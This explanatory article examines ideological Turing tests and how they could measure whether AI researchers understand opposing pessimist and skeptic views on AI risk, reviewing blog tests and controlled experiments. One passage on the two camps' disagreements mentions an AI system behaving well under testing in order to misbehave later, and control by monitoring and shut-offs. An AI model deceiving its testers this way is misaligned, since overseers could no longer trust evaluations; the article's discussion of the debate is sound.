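# Ideological Turing tests of how well AI researchers understand opposing views on AI risk

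## What is an ideological Turing test, and which views on AI risk would it cover?

In an ideological Turing test (ITT), a person states a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge whether the statement could have come from a real believer. The name comes from the computer scientist Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a human judge talks with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. The ideological version began in an argument about American politics. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Some put the chance of human extinction above 95 percent, while others regard the scenario as speculation. An employer hiring such researchers could ask each candidate for a probability, or could have a skeptic write as a "doomer" and see whether real doomers notice. It is an open question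 whether the second exercise tells the employer more about how widely a person can think.

### Caplan's proposal

In 2011 Sophie Roell interviewed the economist and newspaper columnist Paul Krugman about the books that had made him a liberal. In the interview, *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, she asked whether liberals were so sure of being right that they paid little attention to conservative arguments. Krugman replied that conservatives were the ones who didn't pay attention. He claimed that a liberal can give a coherent account of what a conservative would say, because people like him listen, but that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, the school that favors government spending in a slump, cannot explain a Keynesian argument. He said that conservatives who try to describe what liberals want come up with oddities, such as a wish to put everybody on trains because trains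 make people more open to collectivism. He qualified his answer with "In my experience with these things" and offered no data.

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, answered in June 2011 on Econlib, an economics website. He quoted Krugman without the hedge, as one reader complained in the comments, and this made the claim look more sweeping than it was. Caplan doubted the claim but liked the standard behind it, and proposed that they both take a test. He would join five random liberals with social science PhDs in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarian PhDs, questioned and judged by libertarian readers.

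Caplan set no pass mark. With six people in the room, a voter who guesses at random picks the impostor one time in six, so even an impostor nobody can tell from the others would get about 17 percent of the votes. Caplan instead offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. But the two would face different voters, liberals for Caplan and libertarians for Krugman. If the liberals were better at spotting impostors, the difference in scores would partly reflect the voters' skill.

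He was confident because nobody could earn a Princeton doctorate in economics, at least in his day, without learning Keynesian macroeconomics, whereas it was easy to earn one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He also insisted on comparing intellectuals with intellectuals (a point he credited to the economist Don Boudreaux) and people within the same field. The novelist Ayn Rand's inability to explain Keynes would mean no more than Krugman's inability to explain the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. The same caution applies to hiring, where a policy analyst who garbles the technical case for AI risk has revealed less than a machine-learning researcher who does so.

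LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, credits Caplan with the first description of the test, though the people who later ran public versions changed the format. Caplan wrote on Econlib that passing means being able "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". He called this ability "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", which is a weaker claim than proof, and people still dispute how much a pass proves. He also made a bolder claim, that the test can help show which views are right. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it nearly always converts them. He admitted that this criterion was imperfect. It would be hard to use on AI risk, because well-informed people on both sides might pass and keep their views, which would count against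 both positions.

Caplan took his standard from a line in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought that, outside mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, so a person who does not know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring his own opinion. Mill wanted him to hear those reasons from people who believe them, not just from his own teachers, and to put himself in the "mental position" of those who think differently. This is close to what an ITT contestant does, and it explains why the judges should be people who hold the view being presented. But Mill was arguing about what entitles someone to an opinion, and he had no measurements of whether people who understand opposing views do better work.

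The ITT is easy to confuse with two similar exercises. One is steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an opposing argument, whether or not the people who hold that view would recognize it. A strong steelman can therefore fail an ITT because no believer talks that way. The other is predicting the other side's forecasts, such as the year pessimists expect some AI milestone, which requires knowing their conclusions but not their reasons.

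### The pessimist and the skeptic

A pessimist, or "doomer", thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe unless its development changes course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* explains their reasoning, which starts from how companies make today's systems. Engineers who build a television understand its parts and how they fit together. Companies make a large language model by training it on huge amounts of text until it learns to predict the next word, and nobody understands exactly how the resulting numbers solve problems. This makes unwanted behavior hard to prevent. For example, chatbots have flattered some users into delusions,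 although no one trained them to, and the flattery has continued after companies tried to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any human and than humanity collectively, would kill everyone. They also think safety research is nowhere near ready to control one, so they want all efforts to build it to stop, if necessary by bombing data centers.

A skeptic thinks that such a catastrophe is very unlikely or that the arguments for expecting it are weak. A widely discussed statement of this position is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because a new method changes little until firms turn it into products and institutions reorganize around them. They expect people to stay in control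 throughout, using audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs. They also argue that a system that interpreted instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes uses long before anyone trusted it with high-stakes ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research can help find out. They argue that it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real odds, if nobody intervened, were either 0 or 100 percent, and further measurement could settle which. An analyst's 10 percent estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects a future that nobody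 can yet know.

An impostor relying on the popular image of either camp would miss things that its members take for granted. Yudkowsky believes that aligning a superintelligence with human values is possible in principle, and he eventually wants one to help humanity settle elsewhere before the sun dies. A text that presented him as an enemy of technology would therefore expose its writer as an impostor. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that impacts will come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers drawn to their thesis by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had possibly not understood it.

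### Where the two sides part

A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the main crux on a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. As they describe it, pessimists doubt that anyone can keep a highly capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they rely on alignment, which means trying to ensure that even a very powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the chain earlier by limiting the power, and they expect much less from alignment. The two camps also disagree about whether testers could catch a system that behaves well under testing in order to misbehave later. Pessimists expect a superintelligent system to defeat every attempt at detection, while Narayanan and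 Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem in which testers can examine the system's internals and use AI tools of their own.

Scott Alexander drew up a longer list for the other side. He is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* he disputes six theses that he finds in the essay:

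- advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists;
- strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress;
- superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible;
- control without alignment is enough to contain the risk;
- one can set aside a category of "speculative" risks;
- nobody should prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that Alexander's cruxes were quite different from their own. He gave great weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They had barely mentioned it, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the technology. He also discussed what evolution on the savanna had equipped humans to do when considering whether AI could far outdo people at forecasting, although they had explicitly refused to measure human ability by biology.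 Alexander was rebutting their essay, not attempting an ITT, and the complaint comes from the people he criticized. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it at least a partial crux for them. Still, a well-informed opponent and the holders of a view disagreed about what the view rests on, and anyone scoring an ITT on AI risk would have to settle that first.

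The test would also have to specify whose view it covers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it will. Each group has a strong and a weak variant. Among transformationalists, for example, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered the transformation inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. These categories don't match the split between pessimists and skeptics about catastrophe, because transformationalists include both people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it.

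Skeptics about catastrophe are just as divided. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses those who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptics only in that they doubt there will be a catastrophe. They worry at length about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and they reject the label "AI skeptics". A panel of Andreessen's admirers might well judge a perfect imitation of their essay to be fake. Pessimists also disagree among themselves. Some of the people whom Yudkowsky persuaded went to work at the big AI companies to make them safer, and he now despairs of even the best-intentioned safety efforts. A safety researcher at one of those companies could take a text that calls for bombing data centers as parody.

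"Argue the pessimist case" is therefore too vague an instruction. It would need to name a claim and the people who hold it, such as Soares's view that companies must stop building superintelligence now, and the judges would need to share that view. The instruction would also need a date. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, covers much of the same material as Alexander with another year's evidence, so judges may find an imitation of the April 2025 essay out of date.

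It is unclear from Caplan's reasoning about schooling which camp would do better. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the literature on superintelligence is copious and has much older intellectual roots than their own school, so a skeptic has plenty to study. But they also find that many people already share their framework without having put it into words, so a pessimist may know it as the ordinary way to think about technology. One of Caplan's commenters suggested that minorities learn the majority's views by living among them. This could favor either camp, since skeptics are probably the minority in AI safety organizations and pessimists in most other workplaces.

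### Stated priors and cognitive range

A stated prior is the probability of AI catastrophe that a person reports, often called p(doom). Yudkowsky has given 99.5 percent and Soares "above 95 percent", while Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately gave none. A stated prior doesn't show how the person reached it. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology, has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament. Fisher and Severini report that he put his own worry down to being "mildly depressed".

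Cognitive range is the variety of positions a person can reason from correctly, whether or not they hold them. Two people can give the same p(doom) and still differ in cognitive range. For example, if two applicants both report 10 percent, one may have averaged the figures that colleagues mention and be unable to explain why anyone would go higher or lower. The other may be able to explain why the opacity of language models alarms Soares and why Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defenses outside the model, and to predict how each of them would respond to a new incident.

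The ability to see both sides in this way may be rare. The Vox writer, who trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to weigh opposing arguments but could not keep both stories about AI in view at once. She compared them to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck, but never both at the same time. One reason, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, is that each worldview combines its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, so a claim taken from one looks foolish in the other. These are impressions from people close to the debate, not measurements.

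An employer might still want such a measure, because a team that reviews the safety of a new model has to anticipate objections that none of its members believes and notice when evidence counts against the view most of them share. Asking candidates whether they understand the other side is unlikely to help, since Krugman and Caplan were each certain that their own side did. Caplan proposed running the test instead of arguing about it. But he had economists in mind and offered a bet rather than results, so his post doesn't show whether passing would predict anything about a researcher's work on AI.

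## How were the first public tests run?

Krugman did not accept Caplan's bet, so volunteers ran the first tests, mostly on blogs. They recruited anyone willing to write and let readers judge, so their numbers are much rougher than those from later controlled experiments.

### Caplan and Somin write under their own names

In June 2011 Caplan linked to two early attempts on Econlib. One was his own essay in the voice of a conservative, and the other was the liberal economist Brad DeLong's 14-step account of how a follower of Nozick would argue. The readers who commented were the only judges, and there was no vote or pass mark. One told Caplan, "You fooled me," but Alexandra Thorn thought his case on illegal drugs sounded more like a left-leaning moderate's. One reader accepted only one of DeLong's 14 steps as a fair statement of Nozick's view, and another thought DeLong was just making fun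 of libertarians. Tracy W objected that neither essay was really a Turing test, because readers knew who had written it and roughly what he believed.

Submitting a finished essay let Caplan avoid two kinds of question that he thought could give him away. In another post on Econlib, he predicted that he would stumble over current events and personalities because he doesn't follow the news. He also expected trouble with any question that called for a political mood, since he could construct his opponents' arguments but could barely imagine some of their emotions.

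Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, announced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that he would take the test and let readers judge. He wrote a liberal's case for government intervention, and reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but gave no count. Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011) was milder, saying that Somin did okay but that his "liberal" sometimes seemed more focused on disputing libertarianism than on making a positive case.

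Somin explained the failure in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*. The test was not blind, because his readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He had also left out the hostile rhetoric that many real liberals use, such as the charge that free-market advocates are mostly apologists for corporate interests. He wrote in his usual restrained style and spent much of the post answering objections, because he wanted to show that he understood how liberals reply to their critics. But he conceded that true believers are typically ready to attack opponents, and that a writer who avoids doing so seems less authentic. This makes the result a questionable measure of understanding, since Somin might have done better by adding insults, without knowing any more about liberalism.

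Somin also questioned his choice of topics and the kind of liberal he had imitated. He had picked issues on which he thought the left had a relatively strong case, which was partly why he wrote about absolute poverty instead of income inequality. The liberal he imagined was a utilitarian comfortable with mainstream economics, who resembled Krugman but also, as some commenters noticed, Somin himself. A left-wing communitarian who distrusted economics would have been harder to imitate. A machine-learning researcher asked to write as a pessimist could make the task easier in the same way, by choosing the pessimist whose training and assumptions are closest to his own. Somin advised future contestants to run a true blind test and to specify the kind of opponent they were simulating.

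### Libresco hides the writers

Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion, ran the first blind version. Her call for partners and judges appeared on Econlib in June 2011. Somin wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that she recruited fifteen people, some atheists and the rest Christians. Each answered four questions as an atheist and then four as a Christian, and readers voted on which answers were sincere. Readers knew that the answers included both impostor texts (written by people who did not hold the position) and baseline texts (written by people who did), but they didn't know which were which.

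In the atheist round, whose results Libresco published on the website Patheos, 1,133 atheist judges rated each entry as atheist, leaning atheist, leaning Christian or Christian. Libresco scored these ratings from 0 to 3, and an impostor won if the average was below 1. Three Christians won, with 94, 87 and 80 percent of the judges rating them as atheist or leaning atheist. The most convincing real atheist was Libresco herself, with 71 percent, while two other real atheists got only 42 and 36 percent. Excluding one contestant who claimed both labels, the eight Christians convinced an average of about 62 percent of the judges, slightly more than the six real atheists' baseline of 56 percent.

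The Christian round had only 93 Christian judges, and according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners*, just two entries had an average rating on the Christian end of the scale. One was by Libresco, the atheist, and the other was by Kat, a Christian, who convinced 76 percent. Kat was also the impostor whom 94 percent of the atheists had believed, a higher share than she convinced as a Christian, although the two rounds had different judges.

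In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013), Libresco wrote that the Christians had done so well partly because her questions for atheists were boring and easy to guess. The judges had also trusted weak cues. One Catholic won easily because many atheists assumed that no Christian would like the webcomic SMBC. Caplan, who also voted, wrote on Econlib that he had used similar cues. He took a mention of obscure atheist authors as a sign of real atheism. He suspected that a writer was Christian if they dwelt on the problem of evil (the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not permit suffering), because he had rarely heard atheists emphasize it. He was never more than 80 percent sure of any answer.

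In the second year Libresco asked stranger questions. The answers became more varied, and several of the atheists called one another fakes or just plain wrong. Impostors also lost some of their advantage in later rounds:

- In 2012 the three most convincing entries in the Christian round were all by sincere Christians, with 88, 86 and 85 percent, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012).
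- In 2013 a Catholic came first among 11 entries in the atheist round, and 74 percent of atheist judges thought him more likely atheist than Christian. Another Catholic came second. All five real atheists followed in a block, ahead of the remaining impostors, as Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) reported.
- In 2015 Christians mostly fell behind the real non-Christians on the first prompt, according to Patheos' *A (Narrow) Win for T.H. White in the Book Round of ITT* (2015).

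Better questions probably explain part of the change, but the contestants and judges also changed. In a test on AI risk, "Why could AI be dangerous?" would be the kind of dull question Libresco regretted, because anyone who reads the newspapers can answer it.

### Diet, social justice and a spoken game

In August 2015 a LessWrong user called Raelifin ran a test on vegetarianism, and the results appeared there that October. The writers came from the site and a local group in Columbus, Ohio. Raelifin selected 13 texts for judging. One coin toss determined whether a text came from a vegetarian or an omnivore, and another whether it was sincere or fake. *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* explained this method to the judges and asked them how probable it was that each text was genuine. Asking for probabilities instead of votes showed how sure the judges were.

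The 53 judges were right 51.1 percent of the time, and random guessing would give a result at least that far from 50 percent more than half the time. They gave impostor texts an average credibility of 59 percent and genuine texts 55 percent. No impostor averaged below 49 percent, and Raelifin, who had set no pass mark, declared that every entrant had won. Vegetarian judges were no better than omnivores, even at judging vegetarian texts.

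The judges were also overconfident. Raelifin scored them with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives zero to a judge who always answers "50 percent." The average score was −543, and only eight judges finished above zero. The form made this somewhat worse by accepting only multiples of ten, so a judge who leaned slightly one way had to choose between 50 and 60 percent. An employer who asked a panel of pessimists to spot skeptics would need to check the panel in the same way, because the judges' confidence would be a poor guide to their accuracy.

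The results do not show that omnivores understand vegetarians perfectly. Before they came out, one judge argued that diet is easier to fake than religion or politics, because changing an opinion or two can turn an omnivore into a vegetarian. Another reader pointed out that vegetarians have different reasons for their diet, and that people who eat meat have no shared position to imitate. AI risk is probably closer to religion in this respect. Pessimists and skeptics have their own authors, vocabulary and disputes, so judges have more cues to use, some of them misleading, like the webcomic.

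A later test on social justice produced clear winners. The blogger ozymandias (2016, *Intellectual Turing Test*) recruited participants from a readership that included supporters and opponents of social justice politics. According to *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, the best impostor convinced 85 percent of readers that he was an opponent, and the runner-up convinced 75 percent. The runner-up's sincere entry tied for "most likely to be fake" among those by real supporters. He suspected he had written it too hastily and made it too short.

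In *Ideological Turing Test* (2018), Joshua Fox turned the test into a party game, which LessWrong groups played in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. A volunteer chose a topic and spoke for 90 seconds in favor and 90 seconds against, taking 20 seconds before each speech to prepare and to avoid giving away a preference. The audience voted on whether each speech was convincing and on what the speaker really thought. Topics ranged from veganism to "AI foom" (very fast recursive self-improvement). Fox reported no scores, but he noticed that most players aimed to give good arguments, whereas he preferred to imitate a real believer, including the "babble" one might mix in. He also found that people already knew where a speaker stood on the most controversial topics, and that the topics on which they had to guess were usually less interesting.

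### Open Borders hides the test itself

Readers of Open Borders, a site that argues for free migration, didn't know about the test held there in July 2013. A guest blogger called "Land of the Free" introduced himself as a libertarian who had published arguments against open borders. The site's note on his post, still online in *All posts by Land Of The Free*, presented him as a real opponent who had asked to make his case. He argued that immigrants or their descendants would eventually win political rights and recreate the kind of society they had left. Several supporters of open borders argued with him in the comments, and he wrote a second post in reply to Caplan.

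A week later, Roccia revealed in *Land Of The Free* that he was one of the site's bloggers and passionately in favor of open borders. He had chosen the argument because he considered it the strongest against his position and wanted his allies to produce their best replies. Vipul Naik, the only person known to have helped him, knew about the plan and posted challenges of his own. None of the comments had questioned whether the author was sincere. Alexander Nowrasteh, writing on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had linked to the post as a genuine example of the argument.

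Roccia nevertheless gave himself a C+, because the people he had fooled supported open borders and no opponent of open borders had backed him. He compared himself to a Republican posing as a Democrat, who would fool other Republicans more easily than actual Democrats because he could play to Republicans' stereotypes of Democrats.

Comments after the reveal suggest that the disguise was less convincing than it had seemed. One reader had drafted a comment asking whether the post was an ideological Turing test, then deleted it. He had found it strange that an opponent was so patient and never made the usual attacks, an omission that Somin thought had hurt him in his own test. The reader dismissed his suspicion partly because Naik was arguing against the post and would have known if its author were a colleague. Another reader thought a weak passage about IQ read as though Roccia couldn't help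 arguing against himself.

### What a designer has to choose

How much judges know affects what a pass means. Somin's readers knew that a libertarian had written the text and could look for signs of it. Libresco's judges had to consider that any entry might be fake, and in 2013 only 28 percent of them rated even the most convincing real atheist "very likely atheist." Roccia's readers had no reason to look for an impostor, so their failure to question his text is weak evidence that it was convincing, and he had no genuine text to compare it with. Libresco's design is the most useful for AI risk because it shows how often judges reject real believers. The texts would have to be anonymous, since many researchers have stated their views in public. A concealed test would mean deceiving colleagues and could put a fake argument into circulation, as happened with the Cato link.

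Caplan had proposed an hour of questioning, which is harder than writing an essay, but nearly all the volunteers used written answers, which allow time for research and involve no follow-up questions. Roccia came closest to Caplan's plan, and he admitted that the replies eventually became so good that he could not continue the argument. In Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), Libresco wrote that she hoped to replace essays with chat logs. Judging chats would take more effort, though, and her judges were already tiring. When she gave each entry its own survey that year, far fewer people judged the later entries than the early ones.

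Libresco counted only the votes of the group being imitated, which answers Roccia's worry about fooling one's own side. Her 2011 atheist round suggests that the choice of judges may not always matter much. The 123 Christians who judged it picked the same three impostors as the atheists did, though in a different order and with 86, 78 and 77 percent. But one round on religion can't show that skeptics would judge an imitation of a pessimist as well as pessimists would, so an employer should still use pessimists as judges.

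All these writers volunteered, and people who enjoy impersonating their opponents may be unusually good at it. Raelifin tossed coins to decide which of each writer's texts the judges would see, but the writers still chose whether to enter. Job applicants would have to take the test and would have a strong reason to prepare, so Kat's 94 percent is a poor guide to how an ordinary skeptic would do when applying for a job.

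## What have controlled experiments found?

Researchers have run similar tests on hundreds of recruited, usually paid, participants. In some experiments people imitated their opponents almost perfectly, while in others they described them badly. None of these experiments dealt with AI risk or set out to recruit AI researchers, so a test of skeptics and pessimists wouldn't necessarily produce the same percentages. But they do show how much the outcome depends on what participants have to produce and how the researchers score it.

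### Scoring by agreement

Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* recounts a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons that used the method before it had its name. The participants were "hawks" and "doves", students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War. They wrote statements they expected a typical hawk on campus to endorse, and others they expected a typical dove to endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant for their own side. Hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by other hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

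Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used this approach on three British controversies: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They had 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer in conversation and three that someone on the other side might, which made 1,200 arguments per topic. Another 1,200 people each rated 60 arguments, so each argument received ratings from ten people on each side. The raters didn't know which side a writer was on, and they rated their agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

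Brand and colleagues set two pass criteria before collecting the data. Both use only the ratings from people who hold the view that the writer was imitating. Under the absolute criterion, an impostor text passes if such a person rates it "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7). Under the relative criterion, it passes if its rating is at least as high as the average rating that genuine arguments received from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole point.

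| Writers | Writing as | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Pass, absolute | Pass, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers (for Brexit) | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
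| Remainers (against Brexit) | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

Vegans' imitations of non-vegans passed 32 percent of the time under the absolute criterion and 71 percent under the relative one. The results differ because the non-vegans who rated them were lukewarm about the case against veganism, even when other non-vegans had made it. They gave those genuine arguments an average of 4.49, slightly less than the 4.55 they gave to arguments for veganism. Rounding turns 4.49 into 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed the relative criterion as long as the non-vegan rating it didn't disagree with it. The absolute criterion required a 6, which genuine non-vegan arguments often failed to get from other non-vegans. Non-vegans writing as vegans needed a 6 under both criteria, because vegans agreed strongly with their own side's arguments, and 71 percent of their imitations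 passed.

The rounding did a lot of work here. If the non-vegans' average had been slightly above 4.5, the bar would have risen to 5 and fewer of the vegans' imitations would have passed. (The figures for vaccine supporters don't quite fit the rule as stated. Their bar should round to 6, which would make the two criteria identical, yet the pass rates differ by five points.)

A test on AI risk could easily produce the same distortion. A divided panel of skeptics might give genuine skeptical arguments mediocre ratings, as the non-vegans did. Pessimists who wrote as skeptics would then do badly against a fixed pass mark even if they understood the skeptics' views. Brand and colleagues therefore recommend collecting genuine arguments, although a shorter test could omit them.

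The relative pass rates varied by topic, from 54 percent on vaccines to about 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism. Some of this variation comes from the passing score, which was only 5 for Brexit. But non-vegans writing as vegans and vaccine opponents writing as vaccine supporters both needed a 6, and the non-vegans reached it far more often. Pass rates on one controversy are therefore a poor guide to those on another, and the rate for AI risk could fall inside or outside this range.

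Brand and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of high mutual understanding, but acknowledge that a reader could also call them a surprising failure. As in 1972, the imitations scored below the genuine arguments in all six pairings, by margins ranging from 0.03 of a point for vegans to 0.75 for vaccine opponents. The pass mark is near the average score for genuine arguments, so some of those would fail too. With a pass rate of 71 percent, raters therefore did not necessarily recognize the other 29 percent as imitations.

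### What the ratings left out

The raters said how strongly they agreed with an argument, but they were not asked whether its writer believed it, as they would be in the test Caplan proposed. A skeptic who wrote "Nobody fully understands how large language models work" would pass because almost any pessimist would agree, even though most skeptics would too and the sentence contains nothing distinctive about pessimism. A real pessimist who called for bombing data centers might fail.

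Brand and colleagues also edited the arguments before anyone rated them. Some writers had slipped into the third person, so the researchers changed "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles". Others had mocked the people they were supposed to imitate, and the researchers removed the insults because they would have revealed the writer's side and biased the ratings. One writer described a vaccine opponent as "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic", but the raters saw a plain first-person statement of that belief. A person who can't leave out the contempt has failed at imitation in a way that real judges would notice at once. An employer would presumably want to know this, so a test for hiring should leave the texts as the candidates wrote them.

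### Who passes

Before writing, participants in the Brexit and veganism groups rated their opponents' intelligence, morals and reasons. People who passed held kinder views. On Brexit the difference was tiny, with 38 percent of those who failed and 41 percent of those who passed rejecting the idea that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism the size of the difference depended on the criterion for passing. Under the absolute criterion, 44 percent of those who failed and 70 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 56 and 58 percent.

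The large difference probably reflects which group passed more often. Under the absolute criterion, non-vegans passed more than twice as often as vegans, and they have less reason to consider their opponents immoral, since many vegans believe eating meat is morally wrong. Once the criterion allowed vegans to pass equally often, the difference nearly disappeared. The remaining difference is too small for an employer to treat a pass as a sign that a candidate respects the other camp. Because the writers gave their views only once, the study also can't establish whether understanding opponents makes people kinder to them or kindness makes people try harder to understand.

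Contrary to another of Brand and colleagues' predictions, people who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did not pass more often. On veganism, both habits were associated with a lower chance of passing the absolute criterion, although this may again reflect the vegans, who surely discuss veganism more than other people do. On vaccines, the estimate for discussion with opponents was also slightly negative. The researchers suggest that people who spend a lot of time on a dispute may become more isolated from the other side, depending on what they read and whom they meet. They acknowledge that people may misreport their habits, and that hours spent don't measure the quality of the arguments encountered.

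A candidate's résumé records much the same thing, such as ten years in AI safety or ten years of arguing with AI safety people online. The British data don't support treating that experience as proof that the candidate knows both positions on AI risk. But the data come from members of the public, and someone whose job includes reviewing opposing papers may learn more from an hour of reading than a person who watches documentaries about diet.

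Brand and colleagues go further and doubt that open-mindedness is a stable trait. They think it depends on a person's experience of a particular subject and of the people who disagree about it. Their experiment can't settle this, because it didn't compare how the same person did on different topics. If they are right, cognitive range also varies by topic. A researcher who can write convincingly as a vegan may do badly when writing as a pessimist about AI, so a test for AI researchers would have to be about AI.

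### Readers who hunt for fakes

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran an experiment much closer to Caplan's idea, in which readers tried to identify the impostors. They collected the data in 2019, and Mastroianni published the results in Experimental History in 2024 as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. The researchers recruited 902 writers online, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans. Each wrote at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". The prompts were assigned at random, so about half the writers had to lie. The researchers promised a bonus to anyone who convinced a majority of readers. They discarded statements that were unintelligible, copied from the internet or written for the wrong prompt, and left the rest unedited.

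A separate group of 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements, labeled them real or fake, and earned up to $4 for correct answers. They did no better than chance, with a d-prime (a measure of how well judges tell real from impostor texts) of about zero. They were also no better at telling real from fake statements for their own party than for the other, which fits the result of Raelifin's vegetarian test.

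Part of the problem was that readers answered "real" too often. They also felt more confident when they believed a statement, whether or not it was genuine. Overall, their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Readers also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with the party, and they rated the fakes as just as partisan as the genuine statements, so on average the impostors had not made their statements too mild or too extreme.

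Writers' guesses about how many readers would believe them were correct on average, but an individual's guess barely predicted that person's own result. Strong partisans were as good as mild partisans at writing and detecting fakes. Age, education and the politics of a person's friends and neighbors made little or no difference, at most five percentage points. If AI researchers are similar, a skeptic's confidence that he could pass as a doomer is very weak evidence that he could, and how extreme researchers' stated priors are would not show who can pass.

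The fakes did differ from the genuine statements, however, in ways that readers missed. Nichols tried several statistical methods, and most did no better than the readers. But a version of lasso regression, a model that keeps only the most useful predictors, classified about 70 percent of the statements correctly. He later improved on this by adding BERT, an early language model. Mastroianni doesn't say what the differences were, so they may have had little to do with political understanding. One reader who tried the online version recognized a genuine statement from its length, its rambling and a very specific local anecdote. An impostor could understand the other party's beliefs well and still not think to add such an anecdote.

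The researchers also gave 48 statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, and it accepted them as genuine even more often than the human readers did. That model is more than two years old, so this result is weak evidence of how well today's systems would judge.

Mastroianni argues that the impostors succeeded because Americans hear about Republicans and Democrats all the time, and everyone knows which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration. A short statement requires little more knowledge than that. One commenter objected that this was hardly a Turing test, since anyone can write "I am a Republican" and no reader could prove otherwise. He thought readers need to ask writers why they hold their views and how they respond to contrary evidence. A test based on a hundred-word statement about why AI could be dangerous would have the same weakness.

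### When people get their opponents wrong

Other experiments have found much poorer understanding of opposing views. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked Americans on both sides of the debate over ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance reform, to describe the most common arguments for and against it. He paid participants for accuracy and used language-processing algorithms to find where their imitations differed from the real arguments. Participants could reproduce their opponents' case only to a limited extent, and their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. More politically sophisticated participants described their own side better, but not the other side.

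In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt used a questionnaire instead of free writing to ask Americans about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Some participants answered for themselves, and others answered as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants knew which side cared more about each concern, but exaggerated the differences. Liberals were the least accurate, contrary to Krugman's claim about his own side.

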